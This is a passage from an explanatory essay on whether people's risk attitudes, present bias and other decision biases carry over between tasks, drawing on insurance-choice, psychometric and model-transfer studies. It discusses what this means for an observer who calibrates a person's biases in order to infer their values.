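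All 15 correlations between pairs of decisions were positive, with an average of 0.19. The correlation was 0.59 between the two kinds of disability insurance, 0.40 between health and drug cover, and at most 0.06 between retirement investments and any kind of insurance. Differences in how likely people were to fall ill explained little of the correlation, since controlling for past and later claims lowered it only slightly.

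An employee's five other decisions explained 23% of the variation in health cover, while age, sex, pay and other personal details explained 4%. Leaving out the drug decision, the most similar of the five, reduced the 23% to 8%. The five insurance decisions explained only 0.4% of the variation in retirement investments, a tenth of what personal details explained. So an observer who calibrated on insurance would learn something about the person's other insurance decisions but almost nothing about their investments.

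Einav and colleagues argue that people with perfectly stable preferences would still not produce a correlation of 1, because each menu has only a few options. Suppose the prices in one menu lead everyone except the boldest 10% to choose high cover, and the prices in another lead everyone except the most cautious 10% to choose low cover. Nobody's attitude to risk has changed, yet the correlation between the two choices is only 0.11:

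(0.10 − 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.11.

As a more realistic benchmark, they compared employees' health cover in 2003, under the old menu, with their choice in 2004. The correlation was 0.20, no higher than between many pairs of different decisions. In a simple model that allowed the general level of risk aversion to shift between decisions, a single level of risk aversion per person could explain all six choices for just over 30% of employees. The rest might have unstable preferences, or the model might be wrong about them.

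Whether willingness to take risks carries over also depends on the size of the stakes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared the deductibles households chose in three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose in two kinds of liability insurance. Households' ranking by willingness to take risks was stable across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

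An observer can also use stability without a point estimate. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) uses each household's choices in three kinds of insurance to find a range for its parameters. Assuming stability helps to narrow these ranges, much as combining the ranges from Ana and Ben narrowed the range for the brand's value. If one person's ranges for b on two tasks don't overlap, the observer knows that b has changed or that the model is wrong.

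### How much of the low correlation is noise

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking during a day of testing. Some were questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and others asked how often people smoked, gambled or took other risks. Eight were behavioural tasks, nearly all with real payments, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that might burst. Measures from the behavioural tasks correlated with each other at only 0.08 on average. When the researchers ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each task, people's average ranks were almost what random ranking would produce.

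The table gives the share of variance that each correlation would remove if one took it at face value.

| Tasks | People | Correlation | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, money and work (Augenblick and colleagues) | 75 | −0.05 | 0.25% |
| Present bias, money and work (Cerrone et al.) | 77 | 0.77, probably inflated | 59% |
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance (Einav and colleagues) | 12,752 | 0.59 | 35% |
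| Health and drug insurance (Einav and colleagues) | 12,752 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Health insurance and retirement investments (Einav and colleagues) | 12,752 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| Pairs of behavioural risk measures (Frey and colleagues) | 1,507 | 0.08 on average | 0.6% |

Measurement noise lowers all such correlations. If r_c and r_t are the reliabilities of two measures, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself, then

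observed correlation = ρ √(r_c r_t).

Frey and colleagues retested 109 people after six months and found an average reliability of 0.46 for the behavioural measures. At that reliability, two measures of biases with a true correlation of 0.7 would show a correlation of about 0.32. The observed average of 0.08 implies a true correlation of roughly 0.17. Noise therefore roughly halves the correlation, but the corrected figure is still low. They warn that correcting for noise gives erratic results when reliabilities are this low, and report that the gap between behavioural tasks and questionnaires remained after the correction.

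Only part of this correction applies to an observer. Removing noise in the target measure is right, because that noise hides a real relationship. Noise in the calibration task should be left in, because the observer has to work with those noisy scores. With these figures, calibrating with one ordinary task removes a share ρ²r_c of the variance, or about 1.4%. A much longer version of the same task could raise this to as much as ρ², or about 3%.

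A six-month gap between tests also mixes noise with real change. If people's attitudes to risk drift over half a year, the reliability of a task on a single day is higher than 0.46, and the true correlation between tasks on that day is lower than 0.17. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference and confirmed that behavioural measures are much less stable over time than questionnaires, and less stable even than people's reports of their emotions. An observer who calibrates someone in January and uses the result in July faces this instability even if the task is the same.

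Carelessness can also make risk-taking in two tasks correlate negatively, if enough people in the sample are careless, even when everyone's attitude to risk is stable. Suppose most people take the risky option 20% of the time in one task and 80% of the time in another. Someone who clicks at random takes it half the time in both, and so looks bold in the first and timid in the second. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. Across behavioural tasks, the relationship between cognitive ability and risk-taking averaged zero but varied widely, and the way each task presented its options explained the variation. Fitting β and b together on each task, instead of counting risky choices, would remove some of the distortion from carelessness.

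Questionnaires did better in the Basel and Berlin study. Their average correlation with each other was 0.20, and a general factor that Frey and colleagues extracted mainly from questionnaires and reports of risky activities had a six-month reliability of 0.85. Questionnaires also correlated more strongly with reported activities such as smoking and gambling (0.13) than behavioural tasks did (0.03). This may be partly because people described themselves in both the questionnaires and the activity reports. A questionnaire can't replace calibration, because a score for boldness doesn't show how much weight a person gives to a 10% chance, or whether that weight is a mistake.

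### Learning rates and models fitted to choices

Some parameters may carry over better than others. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session and fitted a similar model to each. The parameters for noise in people's choices, which play the role of β, partly carried over between tasks, but less than they would have if each person had kept the same value throughout. Learning rates, which describe how much each outcome changes people's expectations, did not carry over.

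The best learning rate depends on the task. Suppose it is 0.1 when the odds stay fixed and 0.4 when they keep changing. Someone who always learns twice as fast as they should has rates of 0.2 and 0.8, so their rate quadruples even though their bias is the same. To test whether a bias carries over, an observer should therefore compare how the person departs from the best choice on each task. Working out the best choice is hard, but on a calibration task the observer can use the known reward to do it.

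A related question is whether a model fitted to one set of choices can predict another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using predictions of how much money people would accept in place of a gamble. Flexible machine learning methods predicted better than standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as the same group of participants or type of gamble, but worse when the test data came from a new domain. A flexible method can fit the peculiarities of one experiment, while a model with two or three parameters has little room to do so. Shah and colleagues' neural planner was not tested on this kind of transfer, because its target tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks.

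In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of one failure of transfer by comparing networks trained on a large online collection of choices between gambles with networks trained on laboratory data. When one gamble was plainly better, online participants split more evenly between the two than laboratory participants did, which suggests they chose more noisily. Adding structured noise to a network trained on the laboratory data made it predict the online choices better than any other model that had not trained on them. So an observer who moves between settings may be able to keep b and re-estimate only β, which takes far less data than estimating both again.

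The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in nearly every experiment, and also did well when they changed the story around a task, its structure, or its subject. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) dispute that it works as people do, reporting that it can recall far longer strings of digits than any person.

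Like Christiano's perfect imitator, Centaur has no separate reward and planner, so even perfect predictions would not separate values from mistakes. An observer could still use Centaur to simulate how people like Ben would behave on a calibration task that nobody has run, and fit a planner to the results. Any error in the simulation would carry over to the planner, so the observer would need at least some real choices to check the planner against.

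### Conditions that favour transfer

The evidence supports using calibration tasks that closely resemble the target. The two disability decisions at Alcoa had nearly the same format, and their correlation was three times the average. In the Basel and Berlin study, the only factor that behavioural tasks shared came from tasks in which people chose between described lotteries. The stakes are also worth matching, given the results for liability insurance, and so is the type of reward, since money and work gave different averages in both experiments on present bias.

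The calibration task should have the same time pressure as the task it is used for, because hurried people make more random errors. For example, a β estimated from the steering task that Ghosal and colleagues used would be too low for their route comparisons.

Practice can change a bias within a single task. Augenblick and colleagues ran their three-week schedule twice with the same people. Participants cut their immediate work by about 2.5 tasks in the first round, but the average over both rounds was 1.6, which implies a cut of about 0.7 in the second. They also got faster, taking 54 seconds for a row of Greek letters at the start and 46 by the end. Practice may not be the only cause, because by the second round many participants had asked for their revisions to count less often. But an observer who calibrates a beginner and then watches them for months should expect to calibrate again.

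People who understand a decision well may also be more consistent. At Alcoa, the correlation between health cover and retirement investments was 0.08 for employees who adjusted their investments during the year and 0.05 for those who didn't. It was also higher for older and better-paid employees. Einav and colleagues suggest that such people may make fewer errors in turning their preferences into choices. But the differences are small, and even 0.08 is too low to be useful for an individual.

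Making the calibration task more like the target makes the reward less certain. The observer knows the reward in a laboratory game because the game is artificial, but in a task closer to writing a paper at home, the person's own motives also matter. A fixed payment for dull work over several weeks, as at Berkeley, is a reasonable compromise. The effort and delays are real, and few people have any reason besides the payment to transcribe random Greek letters.

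### Testing transfer with a held-out task

An observer can test how well a bias carries over by using two calibration tasks, A and B, both with known rewards. The observer fits β and b to each person's choices on A alone, then uses them to predict the same person's choices on B.

The prediction needs to be compared with two others. The first uses the average parameters of other people on B, and shows whether individual calibration adds anything. The second uses the person's own parameters on B, fitted to half of their choices and tested on the other half, and shows how well any prediction could do. Suppose the average log loss per choice is 0.60 with the population average, 0.57 with the person's parameters from A, and 0.50 with their parameters from B. Calibration on A then achieves 30% of the possible reduction in loss (0.03 of 0.10). If the loss with the parameters from A were above 0.60,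 the observer would predict better by ignoring A and using the population average.

The final aim is to infer what a person values, not just to predict their choices, so the observer should also hide the reward on B and try to infer it. Suppose B offers €10 later, and the person is indifferent between that and €8 now. Their b on B is therefore 0.8, but it was 0.6 on A.

| Value of b the observer uses | Inferred value of the later payment | Error |
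|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | €8.00 | €2.00 |
| 0.6 (copied from A) | €13.33 | €3.33 |
| 0.69 (adjusted for ρ = 0.7) | €11.59 | €1.59 |
| 0.84 (adjusted for ρ = 0.2) | €9.52 | €0.48 |

For this person, copying the bias from A is worse than assuming no bias. One person can't show which adjustment is right in general, because someone else might have a b of 0.6 on both tasks. To estimate ρ, the observer needs many people who have done both tasks. With 200 people and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60, which is precise enough to decide whether calibration is worth doing.

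The observer should also repeat each task to separate noise from real differences. Suppose the measured correlation between A and B is 0.35, and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The true correlation is then 0.35/√(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.54. Calibrating a new person with one round of A would remove 0.35²/0.6, or about 20%, of the variance in their bias on B. A very long version of A would remove 29%. To remove more than that, the observer would need a different calibration task.

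Task B has to differ from A at least as much as the target task does. Even a correlation of 0.9 between two sets of questions about money would give no reason to trust the result for work. The observer also has to choose B before seeing the results. Someone who tries ten versions of A and keeps the one that best predicts B has in effect used B for fitting, and needs a third task for a fair test.

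Someone else sets the reward on both A and B, but on the target task the person pursues their own, and this difference is hard to include in any such test. People might plan more carefully for things they care about, or give in to temptation more easily when nobody is checking. The observer can come closest by using activities that people choose for themselves and whose aim is still obvious. For example, a keen amateur tennis player wants to win the match without being paid. If the overconfidence they show in a paid laboratory game also appears in their choice of serves, that is better evidence of transfer than a second laboratory game could provide.
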